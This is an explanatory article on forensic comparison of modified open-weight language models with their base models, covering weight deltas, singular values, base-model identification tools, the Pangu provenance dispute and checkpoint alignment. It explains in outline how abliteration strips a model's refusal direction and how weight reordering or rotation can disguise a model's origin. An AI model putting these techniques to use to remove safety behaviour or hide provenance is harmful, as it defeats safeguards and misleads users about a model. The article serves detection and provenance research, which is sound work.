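# Comparing modified language models with their base: weight deltas, singular values and overlapping edits as evidence of origin

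## Modified models and the traces that edits leave in weights

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that result from training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Thousands of people train such models further on other text, blend them with other models, or remove their tendency to refuse certain requests, and then upload the result under a new name, usually to the hosting site Hugging Face. The published original is the *base model* and the altered copy is a *variant*. Weight comparison means subtracting each weight in the base from the corresponding weight in the variant and working out from the differences how the model was altered. Each common method changes the weights in a characteristic way, so the differences often reveal the method and sometimes the maker.

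Most people who download an "uncensored" or fine-tuned model can judge it only by its name and its uploader's description, which may say very little. The publisher HauhauCS, whose 22 uncensored models had more than five million combined monthly downloads in April 2026, described their technique as "my own private methods and tools". DreamFast, who writes about modified models under that name, disputes this account in *reaper-abliteration analysis*. Descriptions can also be wrong. For Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast compared 23 variants of a small Google model. One of them, advertised with an uncensored lineage, complied with 123 of 400 harmful test requests, exactly as many as the unmodified model. Two others, published under different names, had bit-for-bit identical weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recount in *modelDNA* that Reflection-70B passed for a breakthrough fine-tune in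 September 2024 until volunteers compared its weights and found that the claims did not hold up.

### How many variants, and how few declared parents

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. The two counts agree only in order of magnitude, because they cover different periods and sort the models differently. The 10a Labs search started from keywords and known producers, so it will have missed variants whose uploaders gave no hint of the change.

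10a Labs found that makers released about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after the release of Heretic, a program that reduces uncensoring a model to one terminal command. Its findings on distribution matter more for identifying who made a file. Only 24% of the accounts that produce uncensored models also redistribute them, and three redistributors account for 52% of the compressed copies, so the name on the download page is often not that of the person who made the edit.

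Missing parentage is a problem across Hugging Face, not only among uncensored models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, tried to draw the family tree of the 1.5 million models then on the site. Over 60% of the tree was unknown, mainly because uploaders do not say which model they started from. Bin Adil and Aamir restate this finding as over 60% of models having no documented parentage, on a site that had grown to 2.9 million repositories by July 2026. Uploaders can name the base model in an optional field, but nobody verifies it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that uploaders had filled in this field for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) as of August 2025.

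The remaining 70% is an upper bound on the share of models with a hidden parent, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare. Even a completed description may not name the immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and judged about 40% to have informative descriptions. Based on a manual reading of 500 descriptions, it estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent. Many named only the root of the family and left out the models in between.

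### Weight matrices and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers compute mostly with weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. For instance, the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3) turns the vector (1, 0) into (3, 4). A model file stores each matrix as a named block called a *tensor*. Gemma 4 12B, a Google model used in many of the later examples, has 48 layers, vectors 3,840 numbers long and, according to Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, 666 tensors.

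The vector for a token does not start afresh at each layer. A layer computes a contribution and adds it to what is already there, which *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives as

x_next = x + F(x; W)

where x is the vector on arrival, W the layer's weights and F the computation they perform. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Some matrices take their input from it and others add their output to it, and the literature calls them readers and writers; *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), a paper on defending models against this kind of editing, uses the same division. The main writers are the matrix at the end of each attention block (named o_proj in many files) and the one at the end of each feed-forward block (down_proj). A *direction* in the stream is a fixed pattern across its thousands of numbers, and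 a model can represent a property of the text by how strongly that pattern is present.

### Four ways of changing a model

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This can change any weight in any layer, and nothing forces the changes into a simple pattern. To uncensor a model this way, a maker trains it on conversations that contain no refusals. Fine-tuning is also the most downloaded kind of modification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to supervised fine-tunes and 16% to models with continued pretraining, a heavier form of further training.

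LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original matrix fixed and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, multiplied by a scaling factor. For a matrix of 3,840 by 3,840, a LoRA of rank 2 learns 2 × (3,840 + 3,840) = 15,360 numbers, while full fine-tuning could change 14.7 million. The maker can publish A and B as a separate adapter file, which reveals the method, or add the scaled product BA to the original weights and publish a full-sized model without separate A and B matrices. Subtracting the base weights from that model recovers the scaled product, apart from rounding.

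Abliteration edits the weights directly, with no further training. It rests on the finding of Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), that chat models represent refusal largely as one direction in the residual stream. The edit removes that direction from what a writer matrix can add to the stream:

W' = W − a r rᵀ W

Here r is a unit direction (a column of numbers with length one) that represents refusal, and a is the strength of the edit. The product rᵀW gives the amount that the matrix writes along r for each input. Multiplying by r turns those amounts back into a contribution to the stream, and the formula subtracts a times that contribution. When a = 1, the new matrix writes nothing along r for any input. The change is stored in the model file, so it applies every time anyone runs the model. The formula describes the textbook case,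 and newer models may fit it less well. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Removing a single direction made these models comply more often, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

Merging combines the weights of several finished models and needs no training data. Simple merges take a weighted average. Task arithmetic, a common alternative, starts from the shared base B and adds a portion of each parent's change, W = B + Σ λᵢ (Wᵢ − B), where λᵢ is the share for parent i. If a weight is 2.0 in the base, 2.4 in one parent and 1.8 in the other, shares of 0.5 give 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.1. Other methods drop or reconcile some of the changes before adding them, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out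 that every mainstream method is linear, or nearly linear, within each tensor. A merge therefore contains scaled-down versions of its parents' changes.

Makers also apply one modification on top of another, which is called *stacking*. Subtracting the original base from a stacked variant gives the sum of all the changes made since. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models at least two rounds of modification from their origin. *Quantization*, a form of compression, stores each weight in fewer bits. This shifts nearly every weight slightly, though it isn't intended to change behaviour.

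### Four measurements, on a matrix small enough to check

The *delta* of a tensor is the variant's version minus the base's. For example, we can abliterate the matrix W from above, with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), at full strength with r = (0.6, 0.8). The product rᵀW is (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4, 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3) = (5, 0). Multiplying r by this row gives a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and subtracting that from W leaves W' with rows (0, 4) and (0, −3). The delta, W' − W, has rows (−3, 0) and (−4, 0). Anyone with the two files could compute it without knowing r or a.

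The *Frobenius norm* measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is √(9 + 16) = 5 for the delta and √(9 + 16 + 16 + 9) ≈ 7.07 for W. The *relative edit size* is the first divided by the second, or 0.71. It is this high only because the toy matrix has two rows and r accounts for half of what it writes; in a real matrix, r is one direction among thousands.

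*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two lists, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). Written as a list, the delta above is (−3, 0, −4, 0). If a second maker applies the same r at half strength, the delta is (−1.5, 0, −2, 0), and the cosine between the two is (4.5 + 8) / (5 × 2.5) = 1. If a third person instead fine-tunes the model and produces a delta with rows (4, 1.5) and (−3, 2), its cosine with the first delta is 0, because −3 × 4 and −4 × −3 cancel.

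For comparing models fine-tuned from the same base, the cosine between whole weights is much less informative than the cosine between deltas. Such models have nearly identical weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir report cosines of 0.99 and above between them, however they were modified. Once the base is subtracted, the changes from separate training runs are nearly perpendicular.

*Singular value decomposition*, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of *rank-one* pieces, each a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, and orders the pieces by strength. The strengths are the singular values. The abliteration delta consists of one piece of strength 5, the column (0.6, 0.8) times the row (−1, 0), and the column is r itself. An abliteration delta has this form however big the matrix is, because −a r rᵀW is one column, r, times one row, −a rᵀW. The fine-tuning delta needs two pieces, with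 strengths 5 and 2.5. The squared singular values always add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which is 25 + 6.25 = 31.25 for the fine-tuning delta. The strongest piece accounts for 80% of the squared norm of the fine-tuning delta and all of that of the abliteration delta.

### Abliterlitics and its author

Much of the published evidence on uncensored variants comes from Abliterlitics, an open-source toolkit by DreamFast, and the reports DreamFast produces with it. Each report runs the same four kinds of test on a set of variants and their base. The first compares weights tensor by tensor, using the measurements above. The second uses KL divergence to measure how far a variant's word probabilities have drifted from the base's on harmless prompts. The third is a suite of ability benchmarks, and the fourth is a set of 400 harmful requests. The Gemma 4 12B report covers twelve variants and took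 about 165 hours of GPU time. Its weight comparison needed no GPU and ran in about two and a half hours on an ordinary CPU.

These published measurements are the work of one person, DreamFast, who invites corrections and lists what went wrong, including a first KL run that returned no valid number for any of the twelve variants. DreamFast is also the accuser of HauhauCS in one of the field's disputes, which is a reason for caution with reports that touch on it. The weight figures are the easiest part to check, because anyone can download the same files and repeat the subtraction. Another public tool, modeldelta, computes norms, cosines and SVDs of deltas in much the same way as Abliterlitics.

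### What to ask of a comparison

The owner of a model file of unknown origin can investigate four questions, in order. The first is which base the variant came from, because subtracting the wrong base yields a delta that doesn't correspond to any actual edit. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to answer this question from a small sample of the weights. The second is how the variant was made, which the size, location and rank of the delta can indicate. The third is whether the variant is related to others of the same base, since a high cosine between their deltas needs an explanation. The fourth is how the edit changed the model's behaviour, which is hard to judge from the weights. Among the Gemma 4 12B variants, Abliterlitics recorded the greatest loss of refusal in one with 12 changed tensors and a much smaller loss in one with 144.

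## Finding the base model when it is undeclared or disguised

Every later measurement starts by subtracting the base's weights, so a wrong base makes them all wrong. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in a developer's pretrained model, 1.05 in the chat model the developer made from it, and 1.06 in someone's uncensored copy of the chat model. Subtracting the chat model leaves 0.01, which is what the uncensoring changed. Subtracting the pretrained model leaves 0.06, and five sixths of that is the developer's change. A base from another family is even worse, and if its weight matrices have the same shapes, the subtraction still runs without an error.

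That second mistake is usually easy to spot. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of six other models. The differences formed a narrow bell shape around zero for three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, but spread much more widely for three models from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, whose architecture is almost identical. The researchers also counted how many bits differ between corresponding weights and used that count to cluster 311 models by family.

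### Why a fine-tune stays almost parallel to its base

Flattened into one long list, a base tensor is a vector w, and the fine-tune's version of it is w + δ. If the change δ is roughly perpendicular to w, and ε is the relative edit size, the cosine between the two versions is

cos = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

If an edit is orthogonal to the base weights and its norm is 5% of theirs, the cosine similarity between the base and edited weights is 0.9988. At 20%, it is still 0.98. Fine-tuning starts at the base and takes small steps, so the edit is usually small relative to the base weights.

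Two models that started from different random weights have no such connection. The cosine between their weights is a sum of millions of positive and negative products that nearly cancel. For two random lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. A 3,840 by 3,840 matrix has 3,840² entries, so chance gives a cosine of about 1/3,840, or 0.0003.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why models trained independently on much the same text end up with different internal coordinates. These coordinates are arbitrary, because one can rotate them, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same outputs. Such a rotation doesn't change the error, so the gradient has no component in that direction and training leaves the coordinates where the random start put them. A fine-tune therefore keeps its base's coordinates.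 The argument is exact for some optimisers but not for Adam, the usual choice. Zhang and Goldstein nevertheless found that their test worked on models with trillions of tokens of further training.

In one example, Bin Adil and Aamir read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file, a copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 compressed to about four bits per weight. The copy's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those of the full-precision parent and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape. By the formula above, 0.998 corresponds to an ε of about 0.06, so even this heavy rounding moved the weights by only about 6% of their length.

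Unrelated pairs don't always score so close to zero. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured 0.089 between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the same architecture, and 0.158 between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. "Near-orthogonal" is therefore a loose description, though both values are too low to suggest a light fine-tune.

### Direct cosine and curves across the layers

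Bin Adil and Aamir credit HuRef, a method from 2024, with establishing that the direction of a base model's weights barely changes during later training. They also credit it with the direct comparison that other papers use as a baseline, the cosine similarity between the two models' raw weights. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, HuRef also computes combinations of matrices that stay the same when someone rearranges the weights, then turns the result into an image that people can compare by eye.

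Plain cosine similarity requires weight matrices of the same shape, and it becomes weaker evidence after heavy training. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2-7B with several descendants. The cosine-based score was 0.999 for Vicuna, a chat fine-tune, but 0.505 for Llemma, a mathematics model. It was zero for two smaller descendants made by pruning.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, avoid the problem of shape by reducing each matrix to one number. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, has four matrices: query, key, value and output, or Q, K, V and O. For each type, the method takes the standard deviation of all the entries at every layer,

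σ(layer) = std(all entries of the matrix at that layer)

and so obtains a curve across the depth of the model. It shifts and scales each curve to mean 0 and variance 1, computes the correlation between the two models' curves, and averages over the four types. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the shorter curve by interpolation. Later papers call this score PDF, for parameter distribution fingerprint.

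PDF can compare models of different width and depth, which direct cosine can't, but it relies on much less evidence. A curve has a few dozen points, while a matrix has millions of entries, and any two curves that drift the same way with depth will correlate. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas unrelated matrices would have cosines near zero. They advise caution with models below a billion parameters, whose curves are noisier.

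### Reordered and rotated weights

Disguising a matrix by reordering its rows or applying a rotation can reduce its cosine similarity with the original to 0. Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping them gives (0, 1) and (3, 0). Written as lists, the two versions are (3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 0). Every product of matching entries is zero, so the cosine is 0, although the two matrices contain the same numbers. Applying a quarter-turn rotation to W gives rows (0, −1) and (3, 0), and this matrix also has cosine 0 with the original.

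The singular values are 3 and 1 in all three cases. SVD writes W as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ holds the singular values. Multiplying W by a reordering or rotation Q gives QW = (QU)ΣVᵀ. The columns of QU are still perpendicular unit vectors, so this is an SVD of QW with the same Σ.

In a real model, reordering the rows of one matrix preserves the model's output only if the next matrix is reordered to match. A feed-forward block multiplies by a matrix W_in, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by W_out. If P reorders the rows of W_in and Pᵀ reorders the columns of W_out to match, the block computes the same output as before. Some file converters reorder rows for legitimate reasons, so a low cosine similarity doesn't imply that someone tried to disguise the model.

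*Ghost in the Transformer* compared altered copies of Llama-2-7B with the original on the cosine-based measure. A reordered copy scored only 0.386, although its behaviour was unchanged, and a rescaled copy scored 0.597. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the feed-forward units of four public chat models, the models' cosine similarity to the base fell by 0.93 to 0.99.

Rescaling is harder to handle than reordering. Tripling the second row of diag(3, 1), and dividing by three in the next matrix, gives diag(3, 3), whose singular values are 3 and 3. Wang and colleagues therefore use products of matrices in their method, GhostSpec. Within an attention head, one can replace W_v by CW_v and W_o by W_oC⁻¹, for any invertible C, without changing the output. The product stays the same:

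(W_o C⁻¹)(C W_v) = W_o W_v

The same cancellation occurs in the product of the query and key matrices. GhostSpec takes the leading singular values of both products at each layer, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between two models. If the models differ in depth, an alignment step pairs their layers. The reordered and rescaled copies of Llama-2-7B both scored 0.976, and the two pruned descendants that had scored zero on cosine similarity scored 0.89 and 0.90.

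On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed relatives and no false alarms. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the same 55 pairs, so performance on new models would probably be somewhat lower. GhostSpec gave one unrelated model, OPT-6.7B, a score of 0.50.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, compress the singular values further, to one number per matrix. They square the singular values, take the largest k of them (half the total), and compute

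α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ*)

where the λᵢ are those k values and λ* is the next one down. For diag(3, 1) the squares are 9 and 1, so α = 1 + 1/ln 9 ≈ 1.46. Doubling the whole matrix makes them 36 and 4, with the same ratio and the same α. In their example, Llama-3.1 and Tulu 3, a model that another organisation trained from it, both have an α of about 2.85, and Llama-2 differs clearly.

However, many different matrices share the same singular values, so comparing only these values leaves out a lot of information. Thakur and Khoury tested a distance between singular values on GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With no disguise, the distance scored 0.73 and plain cosine similarity scored 1. Zhang's and Wang's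 results come from models at least a hundred times larger, which may explain why they differ from Thakur and Khoury's.

Zhang and Goldstein recover the rearrangement instead of avoiding it. They start from the embedding tables E and E', which hold one row per token. Because the tokens are known, the rows already correspond, and only the columns can differ. The method finds the rotation U that brings E closest to E', then the reordering P that best matches U. For vectors of length d, the probability that a match this good arises by chance is about

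p = d! × exp(−t² / 2)

where t is the sum of the diagonal entries of PUᵀ, at most d, and the factor d! allows for the number of reorderings to choose from. With d = 4,096, p falls below 1 once t exceeds about 245, or 6% of its maximum, and shrinks extremely fast beyond that. Even a faint match is thus decisive. Disguise of this kind seems to be rare in practice: no model in the benchmark they used had rearranged attention heads. Deliberate evasion is possible all the same, so a low score on any of these tests doesn't prove independence.

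### Where the scores disagree

On the LeaFBench benchmark, Zhang and Goldstein report almost perfect AUROCs for two older methods, 0.994 for HuRef and 0.995 for PDF, compared with 1.000 for their own. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) report in *Who Built This Model?* that the older methods' scores fail. Both findings can be right because the two papers test different distinctions.

Chen and colleagues sort pairs of models into three groups. Independent pairs come from different developers. Same-series pairs, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, share a developer, a design and a training pipeline but differ in size. Shared-base pairs descend from the same pretrained weights. Besides HuRef and PDF they test AWM, a 2025 method that compares attention matrices after matching up the layers. Their own score, Trace, uses

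t(W) = √(tr(WᵀW)) = √(Σ σᵢ²)

for each matrix, where tr is the sum of the diagonal and the σᵢ are the singular values. As with PDF, they correlate the resulting curves across layers and average over the types of matrix. The AUROC values are:

| Distinction | Trace | PDF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or same-series | 0.850 | 0.655 | 0.256 |
| Same-series or shared-base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

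HuRef could not be computed for same-series pairs because their depths differ. Only the second row matters for finding a base, and AWM and PDF make no errors in it. A low score for two sizes of Qwen is useful to someone who wants to subtract a base, since neither can serve as the base of the other. AWM is below 0.09 for nine of the ten same-series pairs. The exception is Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B at 0.67, which may mean that Mixtral inherited weights from the smaller model.

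Trace is also closer to PDF than its name suggests, because t(W) is the Frobenius norm. Weights average close to zero, so the standard deviation of a matrix is nearly its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. That divisor is the same at every layer for a given type of matrix, and constant factors don't affect correlation. Trace and PDF should therefore give almost identical results for Q, K, V and O. Trace also includes the three feed-forward matrices, and most of its advantage probably comes from them.

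The evidence for that advantage is thin. Only 57 of the paper's more than 110 pairs are original (27 independent, 10 same-series and 20 shared-base), and the rest repeat those pairs with faint random noise added to the weights. The noise lowered Trace from 0.617 to 0.029 for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and from 0.868 to 0.426 for Mistral and Mixtral, but did not change PDF for either pair. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe Trace as stable under noise. Trace never fell below 0.997 for shared-base pairs, so the problem doesn't affect the search for a base.

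### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, computed their curves for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. This model is a mixture of experts: each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for any token. Its curves correlated with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B at 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. This looked unusually high compared with the roughly 0.3 to 0.7 they reported for other pairs. They concluded that Huawei had copied Qwen's weights into a larger model and continued training, a practice called upcycling, and they accused the company of misdescribing the model's origin in its technical report.

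Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the repository with the analysis went offline, and that the argument continued in the international press while no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

Later measurements make 0.927 look less unusual. Chen and colleagues computed PDF for 27 pairs of models that they class as independent. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7 and five above 0.927, including Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B-v0.3 (0.931) and Llama-2-7B with DeepSeek-LLM-7B (0.956). Their implementation may differ in detail from the original, and their models are smaller than Pangu. Still, a correlation of 0.927 isn't enough by itself to support an accusation, since nearly a fifth of these pairs exceeded it.

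Other evidence suggests a link. The feed-forward curves that Yoon and colleagues also published for the two models look very similar. Pangu scored closest to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tune of it on GhostSpec, which measures something different, and far from unrelated models such as Llama-2-13B. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection that needs further evidence.

The gap between 0.927 and a perfect score doesn't rule out derivation by Huawei either. Known derivatives in Chen's data score 0.997 or more on PDF, but they had ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Huawei's report describes training on 13 trillion tokens. The closest precedent is Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Yoon and colleagues show that its curves resemble its parent's, but they don't give a correlation. Derivation remains plausible, but the published numbers can't confirm it.

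### Centred residual signatures

A score would be more convincing if unrelated models reliably scored near zero. Thakur and Khoury come close to this with a comparison that also survives reordering. They multiply the two matrices of a feed-forward block to get M = W_out W_in, which takes the residual stream as input and gives a change to the same stream as output. In trained models, M has a strong diagonal. That feature is common to independently trained models, so it says nothing about ancestry, and the method removes it:

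R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here d is the number of entries in each of the stream's vectors, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (1, −1), its trace is −4 and d is 2. The method subtracts the diagonal's average, −2, from each diagonal entry, which leaves rows (−1, 1) and (1, 1). It then divides every entry by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is also 2, to get the signature (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The score for two models is the average cosine between the signatures of matching blocks. Subtracting the diagonal's average cut the spurious similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

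Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the product W_out W_in, because (W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in. Reciprocal rescaling cancels in the same way. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the four public chat models, this score changed by less than one ten-millionth.

They then altered small GPT-2-style models in known ways. Copies quantized to 8 or 6 bits scored 0.999 against their originals, and copies with a merged LoRA scored 0.998. Pruned copies, in which a share of the weights is set to zero, averaged 0.937, falling to 0.855 when 70% of the weights were removed. Independently trained models and models distilled from the originals scored at most 0.004.

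Results on real models were similar, except for CodeLlama. Llama-2-7B's official chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996, but CodeLlama, which was further trained extensively on code, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same layout scored at most 0.0004, so 0.336 is still a clear sign of ancestry, but a threshold tuned on lightly fine-tuned models would have missed CodeLlama.

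The method declares two models related if their score exceeds the highest score among a set of independent models. With n independent models, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/(n + 1), or 12.5% for seven models. The very large gap in the scores suggests that the true rate is far lower, but that is a judgement about these particular models. The method also requires the two models to have equal depth and width and corresponding feed-forward blocks. Pangu splits these blocks into experts, while Qwen2.5-14B has a single dense block in each layer, so the method in its present form could not have settled that dispute. The method also does not show which of two related models came first.

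### Why distillation leaves no ancestry to find

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, the teacher influences only the training signal. The student may come to behave like the teacher, but it has its own internal coordinates and inherits no weight matrix that subtraction could recover. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distillation raised students' next-token agreement with their teachers by 1.4 percentage points, while the ancestry score stayed at 0.002.

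Many models with "distill" in their name started from another model's weights. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the outputs of R1, but started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues measured a Trace score of 0.999 between the distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For a weight comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the base, and these methods could not detect R1's influence in the file.

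When the weights don't reveal the base, outputs offer another kind of evidence. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared which words each model ranked as most likely to come next. For each of five R1 distillations, the documented base was among the two most similar candidates, but it came first only once. Similar outputs also don't establish shared weights, since models trained separately on identical data overlapped more (0.48) than fine-tunes did with their own bases (0.39). Output similarity can suggest which bases to try, but confirming one requires subtracting its weights from the model's.

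### modelDNA and its test

Most people with a model file of unknown origin have dozens of possible bases to check and don't want to download them all. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA for this situation. Model files begin with an index of their tensors, and Hugging Face lets a program request any part of a file, so modelDNA reads the index and then fetches only 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix it samples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes around two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.

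The positions of the sampled blocks depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size. Samples from any two models with matching shapes therefore contain weights from the same positions, and the cosine similarity between the samples estimates the cosine similarity between the full sets of weights. Sampling the same positions also lets modelDNA recover the recipe of a merge. The reference database holds these samples for 37 base models, including some, such as OpenLLaMA, chosen because they are easily confused with others.

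modelDNA combines four signals: the standard-deviation curves, the small vectors that hold normalisation factors and biases, the direct cosine, and the singular values. A logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, merges them into one number. If a signal is unavailable, for instance because the shapes differ, the program substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so that missing data can't count as evidence of a relationship. Reordering or rotation defeats the first three signals, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and leaves the singular values. That is too pessimistic about the curves, since the standard deviation of a matrix doesn't depend on the order of its entries.

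The program returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage, likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. A positive verdict requires a probability of at least 0.90. The program abstains and reports the family as unresolved if the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90. It also abstains when two candidates from one family come within 0.03 of each other, as happens with Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3. These rules lead to missed detections, which Bin Adil and Aamir accept because they regard a false accusation as the worst error such a tool can make.

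modelDNA was tested on 15 published models whose developers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents for each. Two models were set aside as known limitations. For the other 13, the true parent always ranked first, with a probability of at least 0.943. None of 107 wrong pairings reached the 0.90 threshold. The highest was 0.66, which would have led to an abstention, although the paper describes the abstention band as empty.

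Guessing among eight candidates would almost never produce 13 correct answers in a row, so the method clearly works on models like these. Its error rate is much less certain. A method that was right only 80% of the time would still get all 13 right about once in 18 attempts, so the test can't rule out an error rate near 20%. The corresponding limit for false accusations is about 3%, which is optimistic because the 107 pairings reuse a small number of models.

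The test was also easy in ways that matter for uncensored variants, because the true parent was always a well-known model on the list and nobody had disguised anything. The two models set aside fell outside those conditions. modelDNA returned no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It abstained on a copy in a compression format it can't unpack, but still ranked the right parent first.

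Even when the scores in this section correctly identify related models, several candidates for the base may remain. Llama-3.1-8B, its official chat version and an uncensored copy of the chat version are all close relatives, and the scores are nearly 1 for every such pair. Subtracting each candidate's weights from the variant's can distinguish them. The right base normally leaves the smallest delta, and if the variant's maker edited only some of the matrices, many of its tensors should be identical to the base's.

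## Lining up two checkpoints and measuring the noise floor

A *checkpoint* is one saved set of a model's weights. Even when a variant's base is certain, the two checkpoints may name their tensors differently, order their rows differently or use different number formats. After subtraction, any of these can look like an edit. The comparison therefore takes five steps:

1. Download the exact release of the base that the maker used, and note its revision identifier.
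2. Match tensors by name and shape, and account for every tensor that only one file contains.
3. Undo any format conversion.
4. Convert both versions of each tensor to 32-bit numbers and subtract.
5. Set a threshold, the *noise floor*, below which a difference doesn't count as an edit.

The first step matters because a model can have several releases with identical tensor shapes. Gemma 4 12B, for example, also has a version trained to tolerate 4-bit compression, and the publisher of *gemma4-12b-text-backbone* started from that version.

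### Renamed, missing and duplicated tensors

Large checkpoints are often split into several files, called shards. One Gemma 4 12B variant came in five shards and the others came in one each, which makes no difference if the comparison matches tensors by name.

Tensor names can also change, usually because a software library reorganises its code. Abliterlitics covers one Gemma 4 12B variant that still used old names and wouldn't load until DreamFast renamed ten tensors. A comparison by name alone would have listed ten tensors as missing and ten as new, even though renaming doesn't change any weights. Bin Adil and Aamir compare models with different naming schemes by first translating every name into a role, such as "attention query, layer 5".

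Missing tensors can also be harmless. In Gemma 4 E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse the attention keys and values of earlier layers. Raschka explains in *kv sharing* that this saves memory and computation, and that each layer still computes its own queries. Google's file includes key and value tensors for those 18 layers, but the model never uses them, and Hugging Face's Transformers library leaves them out when it saves a model. In *Fix Gemma 4 KV-shared layers creating unused projections*, glyphVault (2026) traced a loading failure in another program to this omission, which affects fine-tunes, merges and abliterations.

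Seven of the 23 E4B variants lacked these tensors. Abliterlitics lists 665 tensors for each of those seven and 719 for each of the other 16, a difference of 54, or three for each of the 18 layers. DreamFast replaced the missing tensors with copies from the base, which can't change the model's output. Filling them with zeros would have produced 54 false deltas per variant, each as large as the base tensor. The missing tensors also distort percentages. The variants heresy and mythos each have 34 changed tensors, but the report gives their shares as 5.1% (of 665) and 4.7% (of 719).

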